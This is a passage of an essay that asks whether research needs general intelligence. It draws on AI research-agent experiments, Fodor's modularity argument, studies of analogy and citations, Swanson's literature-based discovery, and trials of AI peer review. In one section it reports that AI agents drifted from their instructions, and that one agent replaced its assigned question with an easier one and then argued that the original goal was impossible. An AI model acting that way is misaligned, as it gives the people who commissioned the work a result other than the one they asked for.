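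Models do worse when they have to propose the research themselves. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models in four research areas with what human researchers went on to do. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and methods as people but seldom the same concrete plans.

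A proposal can differ from everyone else's because it is better, so a low match is not necessarily a fault. But experts who reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI rated the AI ones below human papers from 2026, especially on how likely they were to succeed. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the lowest ratings. Reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but these results give no sign that the models were finding good directions that people had missed.

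### Two unpublished research questions

The most direct test of whether agents can complete a research project is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the main research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question, and an author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

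One question was whether someone could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had access to the open web, rented processors, $3,000 to spend on its own thinking, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

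The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Both reviewers still rejected the papers without hesitation.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
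|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents went wrong afterwards. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it gave some positive results. The alarm agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it had tried to build could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

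The agents also had plenty of warning from the AI reviewer they set up for themselves, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But it listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues count five recurring failures: poor judgment about what is good enough to publish, uncreative responses to problems in the research design, reluctance to abandon a dead end, poor awareness of time and money, and drifting away from instructions. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

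To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Unlike the earlier agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial datasets, it found a real one in which conditions had changed, but it made no new contribution either.

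Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often such agents would fail. Before the experiment, twelve of the researchers' collaborators estimated the chance that a paper's reviewer would at least weakly accept it, and their median estimate was 30%. If that was right, both papers would be rejected 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice 25% of the time. The scores are more informative than the number of rejections, since neither paper came near acceptance. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

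The result may also soon be out of date. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, and Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3 a few months later. But that test gives agents a score to improve, which the agents in the two projects did not have.

These two cases show that a system can have a great deal of engineering ability without enough judgment. That counts against treating research as a single ability that machines will either have or lack. It leaves open whether the missing judgment is a skill that someone could train separately, perhaps on records of projects that went wrong, or something that only a more general intelligence would have. The collaborators could not agree on whether the agents had lacked creativity, lacked judgment or become stuck on an early belief.

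The agents did not choose their questions, so the experiment did not test most of the hard problem. However, the alarm agent changed its question from how to build an alarm to whether anyone could build one. AlphaFold2's makers had also switched to an easier question, but they kept the part that biologists could use, while the agent dropped the part that Nguyen and his co-authors wanted. Its instructions had explained at some length what the alarm was for, as a funder does in a call for proposals, but that was not enough to keep the agent working towards that purpose.

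## Analogy between fields and broad knowledge of the world

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions about machine learning, and most of the knowledge the agents needed was in that field's literature. Some discoveries have drawn on more distant fields. Charles Darwin, for example, arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's essay on human population. If a clue to any problem can come from any subject, a machine with knowledge of only one subject will miss some clues. This is the main reason to list broad knowledge among the abilities research requires.

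### Why any fact may matter

Jerry Fodor's worry about relevance comes from a theory of how the mind is organised. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that some mental systems, such as those for vision and language, are modules. Roughly, a module handles one kind of information, is innate, has its own circuits in the brain and does not share memory or attention with other systems.

Jerry Fodor thought that perhaps the most important feature of mental modules was "informational encapsulation", meaning that a module can use only a small part of what the whole mind knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes his remark that the data bearing on a perceptual hypothesis generally include "considerably less than the organism may know". In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways look unequal, and still look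 unequal after one has measured them.

Fodor did not think that people decide what to believe in this way. His model for that process was science, and he gave scientific confirmation, the weighing of evidence for a hypothesis, two properties:

- It is *isotropic*. Any established fact may turn out to bear on any hypothesis, so botany could in principle constrain astronomy if somebody saw a connection.
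- It is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How strongly one should believe a hypothesis depends on the whole body of belief, since scientists prefer hypotheses that are simple and that disturb little of what they already accept.

Botany has helped astronomy. In 2012, Japanese researchers found a jump in radioactive carbon in the rings of old cedars, which showed that a burst of radiation, probably from the sun, had reached Earth around the year 774.

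An example of the Quinean property is the 2011 result from the OPERA experiment in Italy, which timed neutrinos, which are very light particles, apparently travelling faster than light. Most physicists did not believe it, even before anyone had found a mistake, because so much else in physics would have had to change. The main cause of the error turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable.

Both properties cause trouble for a machine made of separate modules. Suppose one module contains facts about pharmacology and another contains facts about geology. If a fact about rocks explains why a drug fails in one region, the pharmacology module cannot use it. Engineers could give each module access to the others, but each would then need a way to select what to look up. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of those pairs are useless.

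The Quinean property is harder to accommodate. How much a hypothesis would disturb existing beliefs depends on all of them, so a module with access to only some of them cannot determine it. If it had access to all of them, it would no longer be encapsulated, and it is hard to see in what sense it would be a module.

Fodor wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" in understanding thought and how people form beliefs, and he suspected that this was because those processes were not modular.

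His argument is about which facts could in principle bear on a hypothesis, but a working scientist consults very few of them. A biochemist who never thinks about geology may have an excellent career. How much generality research needs in practice therefore depends partly on how often facts from distant fields matter and how much intelligence it takes to find them.

### How an analogy works

Fodor regarded analogy as isotropy in its purest form, because it connects subjects that had seemed irrelevant to each other. A cross-domain analogy applies a structure of relations from one field to a problem in another. Darwin, for example, applied Malthus's account of the human struggle for food to plants and animals.

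*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives the standard account of how people draw analogies. An analogy has a *base*, a subject people already understand, and a *target*, the subject that needs explaining. People match objects in the base with objects in the target and carry over some of what they know about them. Gentner wanted to know which parts they carry over. A battery and a reservoir differ in size, shape and substance, but the analogy between them still works because both store energy and release it to power something.

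She proposed three rules:

1. Discard attributes, which are statements about a single object, such as "the sun is yellow".
2. Try to keep relations, which are statements about two or more objects, such as "the planet revolves around the sun".
3. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

Her main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system, which people usually credit to the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. "The sun is yellow" drops out by the first rule. Four relations survive: there is a distance between the two objects, they attract each other, one revolves around the other, and one is more massive. "The sun is hotter than the planet" is also a relation, but it does not survive, and the equations show why. For the sun and a planet,

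F = G × *m*ₛ × *m*ₚ / R² = *m*ₚ × *a*ₚ = *m*ₛ × *a*ₛ

Here F is the force of gravity, G is a constant, R is the distance, *m*ₛ and *m*ₚ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and *a*ₛ and *a*ₚ are their accelerations. The same force acts on both, so the lighter object accelerates more, which is why the planet circles the sun and not the reverse. For the nucleus and an electron,

F = k × *q*ₙ × *q*ₑ / R² = *m*ₑ × *a*ₑ = *m*ₙ × *a*ₙ

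where *q*ₙ and *q*ₑ are the sizes of the electric charges and k is another constant. The nucleus of hydrogen is about 1,836 times as massive as its electron, so the electron accelerates 1,836 times as much. Change any one of the four relations and some of the others have to change too. Temperature appears in neither equation, so it belongs to no connected system and stays behind.

A well-matched analogy can still be wrong, so someone has to test the hypothesis it produces. Rutherford's atom resembled the solar system, but by the physics of his day, an orbiting electron would give off energy and spiral into the nucleus almost at once. Physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain why it doesn't.

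Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that psychologists now generally agree that people map one subject onto another by aligning the relations within each, though the theory is her own.

Gentner's rules matter for AI-completeness because they depend only on the form of the statements, not their content. A program can apply them without knowing what a planet is, and Gentner and her collaborators later wrote such a program. Critics of these programs object that people give them the statements already in a convenient form. The rules also apply only after someone has thought of comparing an atom with the solar system, out of everything they know. Fodor's problem is about this earlier step of choosing what to compare. In experiments, people are bad at this step and rarely look beyond the problem in front of them for something similar.

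### Analogies in four laboratories

Working scientists do find useful comparisons. To observe this, Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, as he describes in *How scientists think*. He recorded their weekly meetings, where people present results and argue about them. Interviews were less useful because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed.

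Two coders independently marked every analogy in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted a comparison as an analogy only if the speaker used it to explain something or to change an idea. They found 99 analogies, about six per meeting.

| Source of the analogy | Number | How the scientists came by it |
|---|---|---|
| The same organism | 40 | In 31 cases they recalled a specific example, 22 times from their own laboratory |
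| Another organism | 57 | In 31 cases they used a computer search for similar genes; only 6 were recalled examples |
| Outside biology | 2 | Both served to explain a point to colleagues |

In one of the two distant analogies, a scientist compared a chance result from the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The speakers used 23 of the 99 analogies to form hypotheses. All 23 came from within biology, usually from other organisms. For example, someone who wants to know what a gene in the malaria parasite does may look at a similar gene in clams.

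The computer search is the most telling part of the study because it did the step that Fodor's argument makes look hardest, finding the base for an analogy, although people still judged what the match meant. A scientist types the sequence of a gene into a database, which returns genes with similar sequences. If somebody already knows what one of those does, the scientist infers that the new gene may do the same and often borrows the earlier researchers' methods too. The program only compares strings of letters and uses no knowledge of malaria or clams, yet it supplied the base for 31 analogies, nearly a third of the total and more than half of those between organisms.

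Dunbar also cites historians who doubt the famous stories. They say that the solar system played no part in Rutherford's discovery, and that a snake did not suggest the ring structure of benzene to the chemist August Kekulé, although he said it had. Scientists may use distant analogies afterwards to explain what they have found. The analogies that helped them find it are easy to forget, and in interviews after the meetings the scientists rarely remembered them.

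Sixteen meetings cannot show that distant analogies never matter. If one hypothesis-forming analogy in twenty came from outside biology, a sample of 23 would contain none about 31% of the time (0.95²³ ≈ 0.31). Even if distant analogies are rare, one could matter more than ninety near ones. Molecular biology may also be unusual, because the organisms it studies share much of their machinery. A related organism is therefore often the best place to look for an analogy, and researchers in a field with less common structure might have to look further.

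Some breadth did help these scientists. According to Schunn's *Harnessing analogies for creativity and problem solving*, Dunbar's earlier work showed that analogies were a key reason why multidisciplinary laboratories did much better than laboratories whose members shared a background. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, add that scientists often relied on similarities of structure, whereas people in many experiments notice only superficial ones. So the scientists had the skill that Gentner describes, and mostly used it within biology.

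They also weighed evidence together. At one meeting, a researcher studying HIV drew 11 conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or threw out seven of them. In four meetings of another laboratory, 18 unexpected results prompted 176 exchanges, while 22 expected results prompted 23. Confirmation may depend on a whole body of belief, but no one in these laboratories held all of it, and several people with overlapping parts of it corrected one another.

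### Unusual combinations in 17.9 million papers

Recording meetings doesn't scale to the whole of science. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used reference lists instead, on the assumption that a paper's references show which existing knowledge it combines. They analysed 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields as follows:

1. Take every pair of works that a paper cites and note which two journals they appeared in.
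2. Count how often each pair of journals occurs in all the papers of that year.
3. Shuffle the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, and count again.
4. Repeat the shuffle and give each pair a score, z = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

A pair of journals with a positive score occurs more often than expected by chance, and one with a negative score occurs less often. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

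Each paper then has a whole range of scores, from which Uzzi et al. took two numbers. The median shows how conventional the paper's typical combinations are, and they called it high if it was in the upper half of all papers. The tenth percentile shows what the paper's odder combinations are like, and they counted a paper as containing unusual ones if this number was below zero. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% for citations in the eight years after publication. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

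| Typical combinations | With some unusual combinations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Unusual combinations are associated with about 3.3 more hits per 100 papers in both rows, and a conventional core with about 3.8 more in both columns. Breadth and depth thus seem to help about equally, and the best papers had both. In the papers with the most impact, the typical combinations were between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality.

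This is better evidence for Fodor's side than Dunbar's recordings, because a small amount of unfamiliar material is associated with success across 243 fields. But it doesn't show that larger amounts help. Only 6.7% of papers had both a conventional core and unusual combinations, and 9.11% of those were hits. Since 5% of all papers are hits by definition, these papers produced about 12% of the hits (0.067 × 9.11 / 5), and the rest came from papers without the mixture.

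The measure is also imprecise. A pair of journals can be unusual within a single discipline, and most pairs from different disciplines in the 1990s were not unusual. A biologist who cites a statistics journal has probably borrowed a method rather than drawn an analogy. The hit rates are also correlations. Able scientists may both read widely and attract citations, in which case adding an unusual reference to a paper would not bring it more citations.

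Unusual combinations appeared in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of papers by two and 49.7% of papers by three or more, and the larger teams' papers were just as conventional at the core. Perhaps the extra authors bring the extra fields. That would fit the view that a collection of systems can have breadth that no member has, although each human author is a general intelligence who can talk to the others.

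### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a connection between two medical literatures that had almost nothing to do with each other. One concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold, so that the skin turns white and hurts. The other concerned the effects of eating fish oil. His reasoning fits a simple procedure:

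1. Start with the condition, C (Raynaud's syndrome).
2. Collect from its literature the bodily changes, B, that go with it. Patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped together more readily, and blood vessels that narrowed too easily.
3. Search other literatures for something, A, that changes B in the opposite direction. Fish oil appeared to thin the blood, make platelets less sticky and relax the vessels.
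4. Check whether anyone has already connected A with C. Nobody had.
5. Propose that A may help with C.

Both halves had been published. *Platelet-membrane fatty acids, platelet aggregation, and thromboxane formation during a mackerel diet* (1980), for instance, reports that the platelets of seven healthy men clumped less in a laboratory test after a week on a mackerel diet. The researchers were interested in heart disease and had no reason to mention cold fingers. They were studying fish because Greenland Inuit, who eat a lot of oily fish, seemed to have little heart disease.

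A chain of true statements can lead to a false conclusion, because an effect can be too weak to carry through every step or something else may matter more. When Raynaud's patients took evening primrose oil, which also affects platelets, they felt better and their platelets changed, but their measured blood flow did not improve.

Fish oil therefore needed its own trial, and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* reports one. Thirty-two patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which, and researchers measured the blood flow in their fingers at temperatures down to 10°C. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease, so Swanson's hypothesis was at least partly right.

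Don Swanson repeated the method in 1988, when he linked migraine to a lack of magnesium through eleven intermediate connections. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that looks for shared terms between two sets of articles.

The procedure requires no conversational ability or knowledge of everyday life, so a connection between fields can come from something much simpler than general intelligence. But the successes also depended on some intelligent work. In 1986 Swanson did the reading himself and thought blood viscosity was worth following up. If a disease has 100 features in its literature and each leads to 100 substances, there are up to 10,000 chains, most of them worthless. One crude remedy is to rank the substances by the number of separate chains that reach them, since fish oil had three and a random food might have one. Ranking reduces the need for judgment without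 removing it, and each candidate at the top of the list still needs a clinical trial.

The connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was not an analogy, either. Both literatures mention the things that link the two, whereas an atom and the solar system resemble each other only in how their parts are related, which matching words would not find. Dunbar's gene database did retrieve analogies, but only because biologists had found a code, the DNA sequence, in which useful similarities show up as similar strings of letters, and most of science has no such code.

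### Carruthers's defence of modules

Fodor's argument may also prove too much. Human beings do science, and if human minds consist of modules, a machine that consists of modules could presumably do it too. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the thesis of massive modularity, according to which modules make up the thinking parts of the mind as well as perception. He therefore has to explain how such a mind can be flexible enough for science. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, proposes an explanation in three parts:

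1. Sentences in ordinary language combine the outputs of different modules. If one module deals with shapes and another with colours, a phrase like "the corner near the blue wall" can hold what both have to offer.
2. A "supposer" generates new sentences, more or less creatively, as suggestions to consider.
3. A set of principles for inferring the best explanation decides which suggestions to accept. People already use such principles when they interpret what others say and decide whether to believe it.

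None of this requires a single system that looks over everything the mind knows. In his later work, Carruthers adds that a module can draw on any fact, as long as it consults only a few on each occasion. It does so using rules of thumb like those computer scientists use when an exact search would take too long. On this view, the mind is isotropic in the sense that any fact could come up, but its processing stays manageable because few facts do.

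Fodor's defenders can object that a module that may consult any fact has lost the encapsulation that originally made modules distinctive. The two sides may then disagree only about what to call a module. In that case, Carruthers's view would prevail in practice for machines. If a set of systems with shared access to facts and good rules of thumb can do the research, it does not matter whether it is called "modular".

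Carruthers splits Fodor's general system into three parts, which understand sentences about any subject, make up plausible new ones and choose the best explanation. A system that can do all this already sounds rather general, and understanding language was one of the original AI-complete problems. Much of the generality may remain in the second and third parts. Carruthers claims only that there is "no reason of principle" why the problem should have no solution, and *On Fodor's Problem* acknowledges that solving it in detail would take a working computational model of the human mind.

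### Wide reading and general intelligence

Language models offer a practical test of whether broad knowledge is enough to produce discoveries across fields. They have been trained on text from far more fields than any scientist has studied, so if broad knowledge were enough, they should be unusually good at making such discoveries.

In 2024, *Creativity in AI* found that models could write good poems but struggled with creative problem-solving and abstract thinking. It left open whether their best work came from real generalisation or from memory and "powerful interpolation". Models have improved so much since then that the finding is mostly of historical interest.

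The survey also reports a distinction made by Hassabis, which has held up better. Interpolation produces something new by averaging existing examples, extrapolation extends their boundaries, and invention introduces a new kind of thing. Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil was new, but it was far from invention. Quantum mechanics clearly was invention, and physicists needed it to explain the atom once the solar system had failed as a model.

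More recent evidence is only indirect. Zhong and colleagues found no benefit when AI proposals were unlike human papers, but the proposals were all for AI research, and nobody had asked the models to connect it with other fields.

A direct test would train a model only on data from before a certain date, ask it for links between separate literatures, and compare its answers with what scientists discovered later. It would also have to count wrong answers, because a model could include the right one by listing all 10,000 chains. Swanson's fish oil example can no longer be a test question, because his work is in the training data of any model trained on the web.

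The evidence from Dunbar and Swanson suggests that knowing a great deal amounts to wide retrieval, which falls well short of general intelligence. A gene database and a search for shared terms both found facts from outside the field in question, though they could do nothing else. Retrieval is hardest when two things resemble each other only in how their parts are related, as the atom and the solar system do. A program could find such analogies if it had the relations in every field written out in a common form, but writing them out requires understanding what scientists in every field have written. That understanding is much closer to general intelligence than matching words is, though language models show that a machine can understand a lot of text and still fail at many things that people do.

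Everyday knowledge can be connected in the same way. Swanson's procedure could trace the biologist's dying cell cultures to the heating being off on weekends, since unheated buildings are cold and cold kills cells. It could also suggest that a cleaner unplugs the incubator or that nobody changes the nutrients on Saturdays. A language model can list all of these explanations without ever having worked in a building, and measuring the temperature over a weekend will distinguish the first from the others.

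When a test takes years and hundreds of patients, a machine cannot try everything, and retrieving more information does not help much. Someone has to decide which of the 10,000 chains deserves a trial, or whether to believe that neutrinos have traveled faster than light, and that decision draws on everything the field accepts. This is the Quinean half of Fodor's argument and the strongest part of his case for general intelligence. But it concerns research judgment, so listing broad knowledge as a separate ability adds little to the argument that science is AI-complete.

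## Planning, learning and communication in research

Much of the case for broad knowledge turned out to be a case for research judgment. The same could be true of planning, learning and communication, the other abilities in the four-premise argument. For each ability, the argument needs a reason why a narrow version would not be enough, in addition to the fact that scientists use it. The argument is stronger if a machine that acquired the ability would also acquire others.

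### Planning inside fixed rules

Machines already plan some research well. Programs for experimental design pick the experiment that will reveal the most about a given question. Musslick and colleagues credit one such method, Bayesian optimal experimental design, with leading to new models of how people weigh future rewards against present ones.

A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose psychologists have two theories of what £100 is worth to someone who must wait *t* months for it:

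- Theory A: value = 100 × 0.8^*t*, which falls by a fifth every month.
- Theory B: value = 100 / (1 + 0.25*t*), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Both theories give £80 for a wait of one month, so asking volunteers about one month would not help decide between them. For two months they give £64 and £67, and for a year about £7 and £25. The difference is largest at roughly a year, so a program comparing the predictions will select a one-year wait.

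Like Deep Blue, this program plans within rules that people set. They chose the two theories and decided to vary the length of the wait. Musslick and colleagues point out that such methods search a predefined set of manipulations, whereas a new line of research often needs a new manipulation. If the volunteers cared about getting the money before Christmas, a program that asked everyone about a wait of exactly a year would not detect this. The methods can also go wrong when the theories behind them are wrong, and in some simulations choosing experiments at random worked better than choosing them by theory.

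### A project whose goal changed

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was using a new radio telescope to look for quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects. Compact sources such as quasars seem to twinkle when their radio waves pass through the gas streaming from the sun. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed the telescope to detect this twinkling, and the plan was to scan the sky repeatedly for sources that showed it.

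That summer Bell noticed a small smudge on the paper charts that looked like neither a twinkling source nor ordinary interference. It kept coming back from the same patch of sky. She and Hewish decided to record it with a faster instrument, which in November showed pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. Astronomers knew of nothing in the sky that did this, so the two considered sources nearer Earth, including radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building near the telescope. A second telescope picked up the pulses too. Bell and Hewish also found no sign that the source was orbiting a star, as a transmitter on a planet would. Just before Christmas Bell found a second source in another part of the sky, which made a message from aliens very unlikely. Astronomers soon concluded that these sources, now called pulsars, were spinning neutron stars.

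A program that only looked for the best way to find quasars would never have changed its goal. That change depended on deciding that the smudge deserved months of work, which was a matter of research judgment. Most of what followed was more ordinary planning, in which one lists the possible causes and makes the observation that distinguishes them. The psychologists' program already does the second step. Somebody still had to think of the metal building as a possible cause, but radio astronomers know what interferes with their telescopes. Nothing in the episode suggests that a machine able to replan like this could also plan something unrelated to research, such as a wedding.

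The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit this account. They changed their plans readily but made poor choices about what to drop.

Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous who said he was no expert, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to "form new goals in response to novel situations" and pursue them adaptively. This seems reasonable, and Bell's project would meet that condition. But her new goal served an older one, finding out what the radio sky contains, and a funder could give a machine that older goal. Research under a grant mostly requires setting new subgoals under a fixed aim, which is easier than deciding what to want.

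### Learning what did not exist before

Research requires learning because it keeps producing concepts and techniques that later research depends on. Pulsars, for example, were a new concept in 1968. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found one in orbit around another star, and astronomers used the timing of its pulses to test Einstein's theory of gravity. A machine that could learn nothing after 1967 would have been useless for that work. Even checking other people's work requires learning. One participant in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) doubted that AI could judge novelty, since "a new technique may be proposed just a month ago".

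Engineers could retrain the machine on newer material or give it written notes to consult. If all that matters is what the machine can do afterwards, either method is enough, as long as the updating needs no human researchers. Engineers who choose the material and check that the retrained machine has understood it are arguably doing part of the research.

Retraining can also take many examples. In their *Nature* commentary, Chen and his co-authors dismissed the complaint that language models need far more data than children do, replying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this missed how large the gap is between an infant and a model trained on billions of examples. The amount of data also matters for a practical reason in research, where a technique invented last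 month may appear in one paper, whereas a chess player has centuries of recorded games to study. A machine that needs thousands of examples cannot learn the technique until other researchers have used it thousands of times.

Notes avoid this problem, because a language model can often follow a method it reads for the first time. How well notes work depends on how much people manage to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with somebody who already had a working laser. Nobody had thought to write down some of what the laboratories needed to know, such as how short one of the wires had to be.

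Machines have an advantage in learning techniques on the job. A robotic laboratory can record the length of every wire and the result of every failed attempt, and its owner can copy the trained system to a hundred other laboratories. Machines would then have to learn each technique only once.

Research does require learning, though, and some AI systems leave little room for it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *AIGS* that experienced researchers build up practical skills and reusable workflows from hands-on experiments. Their system, BABY-AIGS, is a set of cooperating AI agents that propose ideas, test them and try to falsify their own hypotheses. The proposing agent writes its ideas in a small formal language that a computer can execute. This makes ideas easier to test, but ideas that the language cannot express presumably never get tested. AlphaFold is limited in a similar way. Retraining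 it every year on newly measured proteins would improve its answers to the same question, but scientists also have to learn to handle new kinds of question.

Of the three abilities, learning seems the most likely to be needed in a general form. A machine that can learn any new technique in its field from a description and some practice doesn't have to be prepared for each one. The same procedure should work outside the field wherever practice gives clear feedback, so the machine could probably learn bookkeeping or Portuguese. It might remain bad at things where the feedback is unclear, such as comforting a friend.

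In an ordinary year, new techniques in chemistry plausibly resemble old ones, so someone who thinks science is bounded can argue that a machine might learn all of them and not much else. The argument is less plausible over a century in which chemists had to learn quantum mechanics and then programming.

### Which communication discovery needs

Scientists write papers, teach, argue over telescope time and persuade patients to join trials. Epoch AI's remark that machines may not need every human task applies especially well here, because people forget, retire and cannot copy what they know into another person's head. Suppose machines did all the research:

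| Activity | Would they still need it to make discoveries? |
|---|---|
| Teaching | No. Their owners could copy a trained system. |
| Explaining | Not to one another, since they could share data and code directly. |
| Persuading | Only where people control the money or decide what to accept. |
| Negotiating | Not over their own equipment, which a scheduling program could allot, but still with hospitals, landowners and ethics committees. |
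| Reviewing | They would need the checking but not the written report to an author. |
| Working with human subjects | Yes, in medicine, psychology and the social sciences. |

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West would object to the row on explaining. In *The AI Scientist*, a lesson criticizing the program of that name, they describe papers as "merely a vehicle" for sharing knowledge and say the value of science lies in the human understanding it creates. The first claim supports the table, because machines could do without papers if they had a better way to share knowledge. The second makes explaining part of the goal, as Norelli does, though explaining a result to specialists is a much narrower skill than talking to anyone about anything.

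Research with human subjects is the clearest case in which discovery itself requires communication. A researcher running a trial has to notice when a volunteer has misunderstood the consent form or is saying what the researcher hopes to hear. But reducing contact sometimes improves the science. Musslick and colleagues describe how automated data collection in animal studies removed the influence of experimenters' expectations and overturned earlier evidence that newborn chicks can learn statistical patterns. Online experiments also let researchers collect data from people without meeting them. These methods work for much of psychology, but not for a drug trial in a hospital.

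### AI as a peer reviewer

Reviewing is the form of communication that people have most directly called AI-complete. Stockton's headline implied that an AI able to fix peer review could do anything. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how well AI reviews papers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested eleven AI systems as reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors were false statements, and others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and a commercial reviewing tool did worst, catching 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in total, and Litvak did not measure how many of those that matched no planted error were mistaken. A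 language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions.

Reviewers of real papers have to find problems that nobody planted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own referees and others from three AI models, which had access to the manuscript, its supplementary files and the web, but not to the publishers' sites. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those rated above 0 had sufficient evidence. The last column below gives the share of criticisms with top marks on all three.

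| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' smaller leads are not. The comparison may favour the models because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 and often included small requests that lowered their average score. All the papers were eventually published in journals, so the study does not show whether an AI can recognise a paper that should be rejected.

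*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the largest practical trial of AI reviewing, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human ones. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Of the committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Respondents may have had stronger opinions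 than people who did not answer.

In written comments, the most frequent complaint about the AAAI reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Kim and colleagues' scientists did rate the AI criticisms as more significant than the best human's, but they counted a criticism as significant if acting on it would improve the paper. Deciding whether the paper matters to its field is a different task, which takes research judgment.

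AI can also be used more modestly, to comment on reviews written by humans. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at ICLR, another AI conference. The system flagged vague remarks, questions that the paper already answered, and rudeness. Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, reviewers revised 26.6%, against 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The system did not add criticisms of its own, so the trial shows that AI can edit a review but not that it can write one.

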